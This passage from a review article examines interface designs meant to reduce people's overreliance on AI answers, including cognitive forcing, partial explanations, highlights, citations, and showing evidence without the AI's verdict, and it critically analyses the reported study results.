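Participants nevertheless rated the two questions together as the most helpful for giving feedback, significantly above the assumptions question alone (p = 0.0001) and the what-if question alone (p = 0.01). This may be because two questions give people more to write about, whether or not what they write is correct. Ratings for the two single questions did not differ significantly, so they do not support the abstract's claim that users found the what-if question more helpful than the assumptions question. Among the 12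 interviewees, six liked the assumptions question most, four preferred the what-if question, and one chose neither. People who favored the what-if question said that it tested the AI's reasoning or showed them how much each step mattered.

### Explanations with a part missing

A designer can also make people think by having the AI give only a partial explanation. People see the suggested answer but only some of the reasoning, so they have to work out the rest to judge whether the answer follows.

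In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), de Jong, Paananen and colleagues tested partial explanations on two kinds of task. In the first study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar mistakes in short texts. Each person got a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial explanation or none. In both studies, partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. People high in Need for Cognition benefited more from explanations, much as Buçinca and colleagues reported for forcing designs.

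Partial explanations did not come out ahead, so the effort of filling the gaps is probably not what protected people. A likelier reason for the result is that both tasks have answers people can check. People who see the whole explanation can compare it with the network or the sentence and find where it goes wrong, and each piece the designer removes leaves them less to compare. The highlighted words in the hotel-review experiment did not allow this kind of check, because they showed what had influenced the system but not whether the review was fake. The format also matters. In maze experiments described in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, written turn-by-turn directions did not reduce overreliance at any level of difficulty. A designer who can offer a complete explanation that is easy to check has little reason to remove parts of it.

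### Leaving out the answer itself

Bo and colleagues tested an "implied answer", which gives the AI's reasoning but leaves out its answer. It was one of three changes to AI advice that they compared in their 400-person experiment, the most direct test so far of a forcing design against a flag and a plain warning.

Each participant answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two glass jars. This was a two-stage test with advice from GPT-4o and a small bonus for being right at either stage, so it measures what each change adds to a decide-first design. After the researchers excluded three people who failed attention checks, each of the four groups had about 100 members:

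- The control group saw ordinary advice, with an answer and an explanation.
- The disclaimer group saw the same advice followed by a sentence reminding them to verify it and adapt it to their problem, because the chatbot might not know the full context.
- The highlighting group saw words in red or pink where the model had given its own wording a low probability. A key explained that red meant uncertain and pink slightly uncertain.
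- The implied-answer group saw an argument that supported one option without naming it. For the jars, they saw estimates of the jar's volume and of a single bean's volume, but had to do the final division themselves.

One of the logic questions presented an argument that a theory of supernovas must be wrong because astronomers had found no neutron star after a supernova in 1987. Participants had to pick the statement that most strengthened the argument. The ordinary advice, when correct, named option B, that sensitive instruments had detected neutron stars much farther away. The implied version explained why it would help to know that the instruments were good enough, and left participants to find the matching option.

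On the logic questions, following the advice meant switching to the AI's option. Following an estimate is a matter of degree, so Bo and colleagues calculated how far each person moved toward the advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who first guessed 400, saw an estimate of 600 and moved to 500 has a weight of 0.5. The researchers counted people as following the advice at three cut-offs: any move at all (above 0.01), more than halfway (above 0.5) and nearly all the way (above 0.99).

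The table covers only disagreements. "Took unhelpful advice" is the overreliance rate, and "Ratio" is the appropriate reliance ratio (1 means people did not distinguish good advice from bad). An asterisk marks a result that the paper reports as significantly different from the control group.

| Task and measure | Control | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implied answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Logic:** took helpful advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
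| Took unhelpful advice | 56% | 44% | 38%* | 37%* |
| Ratio | 1.17 | 1.62* | 1.35 | 1.54 |
| **Jars, any move:** took helpful advice | 91% | 91% | 93% | 67%* |
| Took unhelpful advice | 85% | 78% | 77% | 57%* |
| Ratio | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| **Jars, over halfway:** took helpful advice | 80% | 74% | 80% | 45% |
| Took unhelpful advice | 61% | 53% | 58% | 45%* |
| Ratio | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.37 | 1.01 |
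| **Jars, nearly all the way:** took helpful advice | 47% | 39% | 30%* | 34% |
| Took unhelpful advice | 32% | 21%* | 23% | 33% |
| Ratio | 1.45 | 1.91 | 1.34 | 1.03 |

All three changes reduced overreliance on at least one measure, mostly by making people follow less advice, good or bad. On the logic questions, highlighting cut overreliance by 18 percentage points, but the share of helpful advice that people took also fell by 14 points. Neither the 14-point drop nor the improvement in the ratio was significant.

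The implied answer shows the problem most clearly. At the halfway cut-off for the jars, people took 45% of the helpful advice and 45% of the unhelpful advice, so they no longer distinguished between the two. The control group took 80% and 61%. The paper gives p = 0.17 for the fall from 80% to 45%, which is hard to reconcile with p < 0.001 for the smaller fall from 91% to 67%. Bo and colleagues suggest that many people did not think the division was worth doing. Others may have done it and got a different number, since some people moved away from the AI's estimate or past it. Highlighting had a milder effect on the jars, where people still moved toward the advice but less often adopted it completely.

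The plain disclaimer did best on the logic questions. People who saw it took a little more of the helpful advice and less of the unhelpful advice, and the ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). This result is fragile because the table contains twelve comparisons of the ratio with the control group, so one at that level would not be surprising even if none of the designs worked. Neither of the two underlying changes was clearly significant on its own (p = 0.2 for helpful advice and p = 0.05 for unhelpful). The disclaimer also did not significantly improve the ratio on the jars. Bo and colleagues expect that people who see the same sentence every day may learn to ignore it.

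None of the changes measurably improved final accuracy. Across all groups, people got 36.0% of the logic questions right alone and 46.1% after the advice. They would have scored about 50% by accepting all the advice, and 62.1% by always knowing whether to trust the AI or their own answer. On the jars, the average error was 45.7% before the advice and 47.0% after it.

People also judged their own choices poorly. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the AI than after a right one (p = 0.02 across all groups). The disclaimer did better here too, since people who saw it and followed the AI gained less confidence when the advice was bad than when it was good.

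People did not make better decisions when the changes made them take longer or doubt the advice more. The disclaimer added almost no time, while highlighting slowed people down and the implied answer slowed them down more. On the jars, the implied-answer group spent nearly twice as long on the advice as the control group, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate. Highlighting was the only change that significantly lowered all three ratings of the advice, for accuracy, for helpfulness and for how confident it made people feel.

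The logic advice was wrong half the time, and the results would look different with a more accurate AI. If helpful and unhelpful advice are equally common among the disagreements, the rates in the table imply that people decide correctly whether to follow the AI in 57% of cases with highlighting and 55% with ordinary advice. If following the AI would help in nine disagreements out of ten, the figures are 53% and 64%, so highlighting does harm. The same reversal happens with the implied answer. These calculations assume that people would behave the same way with a better AI, but they might come to trust it more.

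The logic results are also limited because they come from only two passages, with fewer than 90 decisions behind a typical percentage in the table. If the argument for one wrong option was unusually convincing or unusually weak, it could shift the results for every group. Bo and colleagues also deliberately avoided factual questions and asked participants not to use outside sources. The disclaimer told people to verify the advice, but they could only think about it again. With a real chatbot, they could look up a date or open a cited article, and a reminder to do so might have a larger effect, or none if nobody bothers.

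## Directing people to the passage or step that supports a claim

A reader who wants to check an AI's answer first has to find the evidence. An interface can shorten the search by pointing to the sentence in a document, or the step in a calculation, that a claim depends on. These designs differ in how much the reader must do before accepting the answer. The table lists them from least to most strict.

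| Design | What the person must do before accepting | What the software can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| A link to the source | Nothing | Whether the person clicked |
| A highlight joining a claim to its source passage | Nothing | That both were on the screen |
| Evidence shown before the answer | Go past the evidence to reach the answer | That the evidence appeared, and for how long |
| A required action, such as marking the supporting passage | Find the passage and mark it | Which passage the person chose |

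### Links that readers can ignore

Many people say they check AI answers without being made to. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. Of those who answered a question about checking, about 75% said they checked at least some of the time, for instance by comparing the output with other online sources. People may overstate how often they check, and someone who checks some of the time can still accept many answers without checking them.

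*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more detailed links would make readers more careful. Twenty-six scientists and engineers at NASA each edited two AI-written drafts about four papers on Mars exploration. One draft compared the papers, and the other defended one of them against likely criticism. While editing, participants could ask a chatbot questions about the papers.

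With the ordinary interface, clicking a highlighted sentence in the chatbot's answer brought up the source passage. The PaperTrail interface split the answer into separate claims, and clicking one brought up the matching claim from the papers with its evidence. PaperTrail also listed relevant claims that the answer had left out, which ordinary citations cannot do because they are attached to text in the answer.

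Participants trusted the AI less with PaperTrail than with the ordinary interface (3.68 against 4.22 on a seven-point scale, p = 0.015), but they didn't edit the drafts more. On a scale where 1 means an unchanged draft, the final texts scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the ordinary interface. Participants also found PaperTrail less usable (4.48 against 5.05, p = 0.026).

Both interfaces offered evidence without requiring people to look at it. The paper's discussion describes PaperTrail as requiring people to engage with the evidence, but participants could submit a draft without clicking on a single claim. More than half of the participants mentioned time pressure. The researchers had told them to aim for 20 minutes per task, and the system took about 90 seconds to answer a new question. One participant reported relying on the AI more because time was short.

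The amount of editing is also a poor measure of error detection, because correcting a wrong number takes only a small edit, and someone who dislikes the style can rewrite everything else without correcting it. The results also exclude 12 of the 38 participants, some because they rushed through without using the interface's features. Those exclusions are reasonable in a study of how people use the features, but they leave out people who ignore links, whom an optional link fails to protect.

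### Highlights that join an answer to its source

Colour can link a claim to its supporting text without a click. In *HoT* (Highlighted Chain of Thought), Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models repeat each question with its key facts tagged, then tag the same facts wherever they appeared in the answer. The interface showed each fact in the same colour in both places. These colours show where a fact came from, whereas the red and pink words in Bo and colleagues' experiment showed the model's uncertainty.

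In the user study, 63 students judged whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right. Each student saw ten answers, either all with highlights or all without, and had up to two minutes for each. The answers came from a pool of 120, half of them wrong. The researchers made the versions without highlights by removing the highlight tags from the same answers. Students who saw highlights could use or ignore them.

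| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47.3 seconds | 62.4 seconds |
| Right answers judged right | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers judged wrong | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Highlights made students about 25% faster, but also more willing to accept answers. They accepted 6 percentage points more of the right answers and 17 points more of the wrong ones. If half the answers are wrong, as in the pool, the share of correct judgements falls from about 76% to 70%.

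Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right, and they estimate that highlights would raise readers' overall accuracy by about three percentage points on typical test questions. The arithmetic is sound, but the estimate is weak support for the design because the gain comes from readers accepting more answers. If an AI is right 90% of the time, the rates in the table imply that readers would judge 82% of answers correctly with highlights and 78% without, while someone who accepted every answer unread would score 90%. Readers would also accept 45 of every 100 wrong answers with highlights, compared with 28 without.

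Models do make fewer mistakes when they produce the tags. On arithmetic questions, accuracy rose by an average of 2.6 points across five models. That gain may not offset the additional errors that readers miss when they see highlights. If a model improved from 90% to 92.6%, readers with highlights would still accept about 33 wrong answers in every 1,000, compared with 28 for readers of the plain text.

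Part of the harm may come from the scoring. When a student ran out of time, the researchers recorded the student as having judged the answer incorrect. The students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. That would have raised their score on incorrect answers and lowered it on correct ones, which is the pattern in the table.

The mistakes that students accepted nevertheless suggest how highlights can mislead. One question asked how many field goals a football player kicked in the fourth quarter. The passage described three, but the model counted and highlighted only two. A student following the highlights would have found both of the model's facts in the passage and had no prompt to look for a third. In a second case, the model highlighted the right numbers but calculated 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097. The highlights correctly showed that the numbers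 came from the question, but they did not help students catch the arithmetic error.

### Reasoning shown one step at a time

For a calculation, the relevant evidence is often an earlier step. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, compared four ways of showing an AI's solution to a school mathematics problem. One was ordinary text. The other three were interactive and showed the solution as text with coloured quantities, as lines of simplified computer code, or as a diagram in which arrows joined each quantity to the ones calculated from it. All three kept the problem beside the solution, with a summary of its key numbers and buttons for moving through the steps.

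The researchers analyzed results from 125 undergraduates, each of whom used one format to judge ten solutions. Anyone who called a solution wrong also had to say which step contained the error.

| Format | Correct judgements | Wrong step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
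| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Each interactive format did significantly better than ordinary text on both measures of accuracy. No two formats differed significantly in time, so the abstract's statement that interactive displays were faster is not well supported. The paper also gives identical overall test results for judgements, error location and time, which is probably a copying mistake in at least one place.

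The first column, described in the abstract as an error detection rate, combines results for nine wrong solutions and one right one. A student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average. The study therefore provides very little evidence about whether the displays made people reject sound reasoning. The second column is better evidence, because a student can't identify the wrong step through general suspicion alone. The diagram's 19-point lead over ordinary text suggests that it helped people find errors.

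These results seem to conflict with the highlighting experiment, since the interactive text also used matching colours and people caught more errors with it. One possible reason is that the errors came from different sources. Zhou and colleagues used solutions with errors that other researchers had deliberately introduced, and gave readers a separate summary of the problem to check them against. In the highlighting study, the model produced both the errors and the highlights, so a fact it missed could be absent from both the answer and the highlights. The time limit and the scoring of unfinished answers also differed, and no experiment has tested which of these differences explains the results.

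Pang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Reasoning*, built a prototype that arranges a model's reasoning as a hierarchy of topics, which people can edit or correct. They report that it helped 16 participants notice and interrupt faulty reasoning. The interface in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) draws lines from uncertain steps back to the earlier steps they refer to, and can filter out steps that contribute little to the final answer. This could help when a solution has too many steps to check them all.

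### Evidence before the answer

People who see an answer first may search the evidence only for what agrees with it. In a preliminary study reported in *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026), five graduate students used a chatbot with tables of evidence beside it. They tended to read the answer and then look for matching entries, and some were satisfied after checking a few rows.

The VArify system shows users the evidence before the answer. It answers questions from FoodAtlas, a database of connections between foods, chemicals and diseases, drawn from more than 155,000 scientific papers. The user sees a short summary of the retrieved evidence beside a diagram of the connections. To reveal the answer, the user has to tick a box certifying that they have reviewed the evidence and checked the diagram for errors, but the software does not test whether they have done so.

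Six food-science researchers tried the system while thinking aloud. One reported looking for answers in the diagram before ticking the box. Another found the delay confusing because the summary seemed unrelated to the task, and two sometimes overlooked the box. One participant doubted that blueberries contain curcumin, the yellow compound in turmeric. The source excerpt showed that scientists had injected curcumin into blueberries as an experimental treatment, and the database had wrongly recorded it as a natural ingredient.

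That check depended on the participant knowing enough to be suspicious. Lee and colleagues note that if the retrieved evidence lacks relevant information that the user also doesn't know, nothing on the screen reveals the gap. A language model writes the summary and may leave out or distort some of the evidence, so a reader could anchor on a misleading summary instead of the answer. The study had no comparison group and did not measure accuracy, so it shows how people used the design but not whether it reduced overreliance. VArify eventually reveals the AI's answer, whereas Google DeepMind has run experiments in which human raters saw evidence without the AI's verdict.

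### Required steps before using the AI's text

Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) tested designs at several levels of strictness in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*. They asked 34 employees of a large company to answer questions about staff benefits and travel rules, writing replies that could be used to train a support chatbot. For each of eight tasks, participants had a conversation, a reference document averaging about 555 words, and an AI-suggested reply that they could use, edit or ignore. Four of the suggestions were sound, and the other four seemed relevant but had no support in the document.

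Each participant had one of three designs, switched on for half of the tasks:

- **Read First** showed the document alone and asked the participant to read it before going on to the conversation and the AI's suggestion.
- **Highlight** coloured the sentences in the document that were closest in meaning to the AI's suggestion. The software did this automatically, and participants did not have to mark anything.
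- **Formulate** made participants write their own reply before they saw the AI's. They could then keep theirs, use the AI's or combine the two.

Only Formulate required people to produce something. Read First made them go through the document, though they could do so without reading it. Highlight only offered help.

The researchers scored the final replies with six yes-or-no questions about faithfulness to the document, accuracy and completeness. Replies averaged 5.77 when the AI's suggestion was sound and 4.34 when it was flawed. The designs did not significantly change quality (p = 0.079), and the researchers found no sign that they reduced the damage from flawed suggestions (p = 0.51). The paper's introduction says the designs improved overall quality, a stronger claim than its results support.

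Participants were already fairly good at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones. They used at least some of the AI's text in 92% of tasks with a sound suggestion and 13% of those with a flawed one. That 13% is about 18 of 136 replies, and 12 of the 34 participants used text from a flawed suggestion at least once. The designs did not measurably reduce this overreliance, but with so few cases the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Everyone had the document on the screen and instructions to check the AI against it, which may be why overreliance was low even with the designs switched off.

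A simple count of accepted and rejected answers would miss some of the overreliance. In one flawed suggestion, the AI told an employee that they could use a corporate credit card for a personal hotel booking. A participant copied this and then added the correct rule from the document, which was to use a personal card, so the reply contradicted itself. Writing an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion did not always prevent overreliance. One person in the Formulate group wrote that they did not have the requested information, then saw the AI's flawed suggestion and submitted a reworded version of it.

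The Highlight design searched the document for sentences similar to the AI's reply, so a wrong reply could lead the reader to the wrong passage. One participant complained that the colours almost never marked the passage with the answer. Searching for sentences relevant to the customer's question might work better, because it would not depend on the AI's reply being correct.

None of these experiments required people to open a source or mark the supporting passage before accepting an answer. Requiring a marked passage would provide better evidence of checking than a ticked box, because the software could compare the passage with the claim. People would also need a way to report that no passage supports the claim, or they might mark the closest one just to continue. The most similar requirement in these studies was that students name the wrong step in a mathematics solution, but it applied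 only when they rejected the solution, which made accepting it the easier choice. To reduce overreliance, an interface would have to ask for evidence when a person accepts an answer.

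## Showing the evidence without the AI's verdict

An AI system can also check an answer for the reader. It can search the web, pick out relevant quotations, explain what they imply and give a verdict on whether the answer is right. The search saves the reader work, but the verdict may do harm, because someone who has seen it has less reason to read the evidence. A designer might therefore do better to show what the system found without its verdict.

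*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* proposes a general version of this idea, called "evaluative AI". The person chooses a hypothesis, and the system supplies evidence for and against it without necessarily recommending anything. Bo and colleagues' implied answer also left out the conclusion, but its argument supported only one option.

Early tests of evaluative AI have had mixed results. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports two experiments that compared it with a recommendation plus an explanation, and with an explanation alone. People given evidence for and against made better decisions and took no longer, according to a summary in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024). The second paper's own experiment found no significant improvement, and participants engaged little with the evidence.

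There is better evidence that seeing an answer changes how people judge. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people faced difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the AI almost stopped declining, whether they had asked for the advice or it simply appeared. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, and nearly twice as confident. Because the advice was always wrong, the experiments show how strongly an answer can influence people, but not how often it would mislead them in ordinary use.

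Average accuracy can hide how many more errors people miss with AI help when the AI is wrong. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes an October 2026 study by researchers at Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute, in which 416 people checked AI answers for factual errors, bias and unsafe actions. They were right 62.5% of the time alone, 61.7% with one AI assistant and 64.5% with another. But where the AI was wrong, people working alone caught 36.7% of the errors, while people with help caught 20.6%.

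*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared AI explanations with passages from a search engine, using 80 crowdworkers who checked factual claims. When the explanations were wrong, the crowdworkers relied on them too much. The AI both judged and explained each claim, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the verdict. A larger study at Google DeepMind showed people different combinations of parts of a checker's output and measured the effect of each.

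### The checker and the raters

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini model gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate by a vote of three. The researchers then asked less specialized raters, recruited through Prolific, to judge the same sentences using online research.

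They also built an AI checker by fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Pro on examples written by people. For each sentence, it worked in five steps:

1. Split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. Search the web for pages that support or contradict each claim.
3. Select the most relevant quotations, word for word.
4. Explain what the quotations imply about each claim.
5. Give a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim in it is accurate.

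The researchers ran the checker 50 times on every sentence and discarded the runs with formatting errors, which left an average of about 33 per sentence. The majority verdict became the checker's rating, and the share of runs with that verdict became the confidence score. For example, if 20 of 33 runs produced the verdict "accurate", the sentence was rated "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61.

The checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while individual raters were right on 75.1%. A majority vote among the raters was right on 80.6% (an appendix gives 84.7%).

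### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

Although the checker was better overall, its confidence score showed where it was likely to fail. Jain and colleagues used this score to decide when to rely on people instead. They kept the checker's rating if its confidence was above 0.62. Otherwise, people rated the sentence, and their majority vote replaced the checker's rating.

This rule sent 280 sentences to people, about 15% of the total. On those, the checker was right only 60.5% of the time, and the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. On the other 1,638, the checker was right about 92% of the time, as estimated from the published averages. Replacing the checker's ratings with the human majority's on the 280 sentences raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

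This kind of routing works only if the AI makes more errors when its confidence is low, and if people do better than the AI on the sentences they receive. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they scored the system, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is. But routing with a range of other thresholds below 0.74 also did better than the checker alone.

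### Ten displays

The next experiment tested whether the checker could help people with the sentences it found hard. This was an awkward test, since the helper was worse at the task than the people it was helping. Jain and colleagues divided raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people, and gave each group a different display:

- One group had no help from the checker.
- One saw its search results.
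- One saw the search results and the selected quotations, which the researchers call evidence.
- Six saw other parts of the output, in different combinations of reasoning, verdicts and confidence.
- One saw a "debate", with one full output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was not.

The table gives rater accuracy on the 280 hard sentences for three of the displays. The last two columns split the sentences by whether the checker's verdict was right, even for groups that never saw it.

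| Display | All hard sentences | Checker right | Checker wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 69.3% or 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (calculated) |

Showing evidence raised raters' accuracy by either four or six points, depending on which of the paper's two figures for raters without help is used. The lower figure, which implies the six-point gain, is consistent with the other two columns. The gain was statistically significant when the checker was right, but the small rise when it was wrong could be due to chance. Raters who also saw the checker's reasoning and verdicts were even more accurate when it was right but far less accurate when it was wrong, so they gained little overall. Adding the checker's confidence score did not prevent this overreliance.

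When the AI checker was wrong, participants were significantly less accurate if they saw its verdict with reasoning, a confidence score or both. Accuracy was also somewhat lower with a verdict alone or with reasoning but no verdict, though neither difference was significant. So the experiment does not show that the verdict alone caused the harm. Hiding the verdict may also achieve little if the reasoning reveals it. In the paper's sample output, the summary says that multiple sources "confirm" a claim about strawberries, which makes the verdict below it, "Accurate", easy to guess.

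Raters who saw only search results, or the debate, did about as well as raters with no help, whether the checker was right or wrong. They may have ignored the material. The debate had twice as much text as the next longest display.

Warnings and extra pay, two common remedies, failed to prevent overreliance. Every group that received help read warnings that the information could be misleading. In a separate test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right, but those who saw the checker's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unaided raters when the checker was wrong.

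The finding that verdicts with reasoning mislead people is strongly supported (p < 0.001), but the overall benefit of showing evidence alone is less certain. Evidence alone was the only one of nine kinds of help that significantly improved accuracy (p = 0.023), and with nine comparisons, a result like that would turn up by chance about one time in five even if none of them helped. Raters did significantly better with evidence alone than with the debate or a verdict with a confidence score, but not significantly better than with the other displays. When raters could earn the bonus, they scored 72.4% with evidence and 68.9% without help, a difference that was not significant. All the displays slowed raters down, and search results and evidence were among the slowest.

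### How the combined system reached 91.3%

The ten groups were too small to produce enough votes on each sentence, so Jain and colleagues tested the evidence display again with 264 people. Individual raters were right on 75.1% of the 280 hard sentences, and the majority vote was right on 84.5%. The combined system then used these majority votes for the hard sentences, replacing the earlier unaided votes, and kept the checker's own ratings for the rest. It was right on 91.3% of all 1,918 sentences.

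That is two points better than the 89.3% the system reached with unaided votes, but the evidence display may not have caused the improvement. The unaided votes came from the first round. The new round was open to everyone who had taken part before, so many of its raters may have had more practice.

A third wave of experiments, with about 471 participants per group, provided a fairer comparison because people with and without help rated the sentences during the same period. Unaided raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 hard sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, and showing evidence made no significant difference. The fullest display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

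| Who rated the hard sentences in the third wave | Accuracy of the combined system |
|---|---|
| People without help | 90.3% |
| People with search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| People with the fullest display | 88.9% |

So nearly all of the improvement over the checker alone came from routing and better raters. Jain and colleagues attribute the raters' improvement to practice on this and similar tasks. Selection may explain some of it, since nobody was assigned to practise and weaker raters may have been less likely to return. Either way, evidence helped the less skilled raters but barely helped the more skilled ones. Someone who checks AI answers every day is probably more like the skilled raters.

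The combined system still beat both the checker and the people, which is unusual when the AI is the stronger of the two. Jain and colleagues note, for example, that teams of people working with OpenAI's code critic did not outperform the critic alone. But the combined system's checker is now old. With a better one, people may be more accurate than the checker on fewer sentences, and a different threshold might be best.

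### Passages, explanations and the whole article

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, tested a simpler choice that many product designers face. A tool extracts facts from a document, and the user has to decide whether each one is right. The designer can show the user the document, a few passages from it or an AI-written explanation.

The 162 participants checked AI answers about three news articles on threatened animals. Each answer filled in a field such as the location of the study or its main finding. The researchers had the model make plausible errors in an average of 30% of the answers. One wrong answer gave Alberta as the location of Scottish research on the capercaillie, a large grouse. A third of the participants had the article as a PDF. Another third had only the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording. The others had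 a language model's explanation of the answer.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (out of 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Wrong answers rejected (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
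| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats (p = 0.08), but people with AI explanations accepted nearly every answer, including most of the wrong ones (last two rows, calculated from the accuracy and acceptance rates). Irons and colleagues report that these participants were significantly worse at recognizing wrong answers than either of the other groups. Choosing the fastest format on the basis of overall accuracy would overlook this difference.

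However, the researchers made the explanation more persuasive by misleading participants about its purpose. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, but they had instructed the model to justify the answer. It sometimes objected to a wrong one anyway. Given what participants had been told, it was reasonable to trust the explanation. An honest attempt to check the answers might have misled them less.

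People who saw the passages rejected about one in six correct answers, perhaps because three paragraphs did not always contain enough to confirm an answer. An exploratory analysis was consistent with this. For simple facts, such as a location, accuracy was similar in all three groups. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations, and somewhat more accurate than people with passages (p = 0.08). A wrong answer could also bring up the wrong paragraphs, as in Ashktorab and colleagues' Highlight design.

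### What people miss without a verdict

In both experiments, hiding the AI's conclusion helped people avoid its errors but made them miss some of its correct judgements. When the checker was right, DeepMind's raters were right 79% of the time with evidence alone and 84% to 86% of the time when they also saw its reasoning and verdicts. At CSIRO, people accepted 84% of the right answers when shown passages and 98% when shown explanations.

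As with forcing designs, the better choice depends on how often the AI is right. If the rates in the two tables stayed the same, people in both experiments would make more correct judgements with evidence or passages when the AI is right less than about 74% of the time, and more with the AI's case when it is right more often than that. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, people in the CSIRO experiment would judge about 92% of answers correctly with explanations and 84% with passages. But they would accept about 60% of the wrong answers with explanations and 19% with passages, and in some settings one accepted error does far more harm than several needless rejections.

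Routing and hiding the verdict work well together because DeepMind's system sent people the sentences on which the checker was right only 60.5% of the time, well below the break-even point. On sentences where the checker was more confident, some of the fuller displays did better than evidence alone, as expected from the calculation. Jain and colleagues tried matching the display to the confidence score, but this did no better than using a single display. On the more confident sentences, the checker was more accurate without people.

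*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that evaluative AI also takes more mental work and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. But the CSIRO participants rated the workload about the same with passages (9.7 on a scale up to 20) as with explanations (9.5), and higher with the full article (11.6). Passages took them about eight seconds longer per answer than explanations.

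### Measuring whether a justification helps

Many AI answers come with a justification that readers can't avoid, such as a worked solution. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of what they call error verifiability, which is whether the justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

A rater first judges the answer alone. Then the same rater, or a comparable one, judges it with the justification. The first judgement may be right or wrong, and so may the AI's answer, which gives four cases. For each case, the researchers calculate how often the second judgement is correct. The balanced score is the unweighted average of these four rates.

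The table shows the calculation for two models on GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic problems. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, got 78% of the problems right, and DeepSeek-V3, a much larger one, got 96% right.

| AI's answer | Judgement without the justification | Correct judgement with it | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | Reject | 0.595 | 0.073 |
| Wrong | Rejected | Reject | 0.764 | 0.263 |
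| Right | Rejected | Accept | 0.893 | 0.950 |
| Right | Accepted | Accept | 0.963 | 0.991 |
| **Balanced score** | | | **0.804** | **0.569** |

A score of 1 means that raters who see the justification are always right. A score of 0.5 can mean that raters are guessing, accepting everything, or making the same judgements as they did without the justification. The equal weights prevent a rater from scoring well by agreeing with a model that is usually right.

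DeepSeek-V3's justifications were very persuasive when it was wrong. After reading them, raters caught only about a quarter of the errors they had caught from the answer alone. In most of their comparisons, Zhu and colleagues found that more accurate models had lower scores, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to reject. One exception was Llama 4 Maverick, which got 90% of the competition mathematics problems right and still had the highest score of seven models. The estimates for strong models are rough. DeepSeek-V3 got only about eight of the 200 arithmetic problems wrong, so its first two figures depend on very few answers.

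All of these scores come from language models acting as raters. To check them against people, Zhu and colleagues asked 19 undergraduates to judge AI answers to competition mathematics problems without paper or a calculator. Each student judged eight answers shown alone and eight shown with the AI's worked solution. They were right 83.6% of the time with the answer alone and 80.9% with the solution. The gap is four judgements out of 152, so there was no sign that the solutions helped, but the study was far too small to show that they did harm. One possible reason is that students given a solution could just read it instead of working through the problem.

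Agreement between the students and the AI raters was moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. In the main experiments, the AI raters reasoned before judging an answer alone but not before judging it with a justification. This difference may explain some of the errors they missed, and people might catch more of them.

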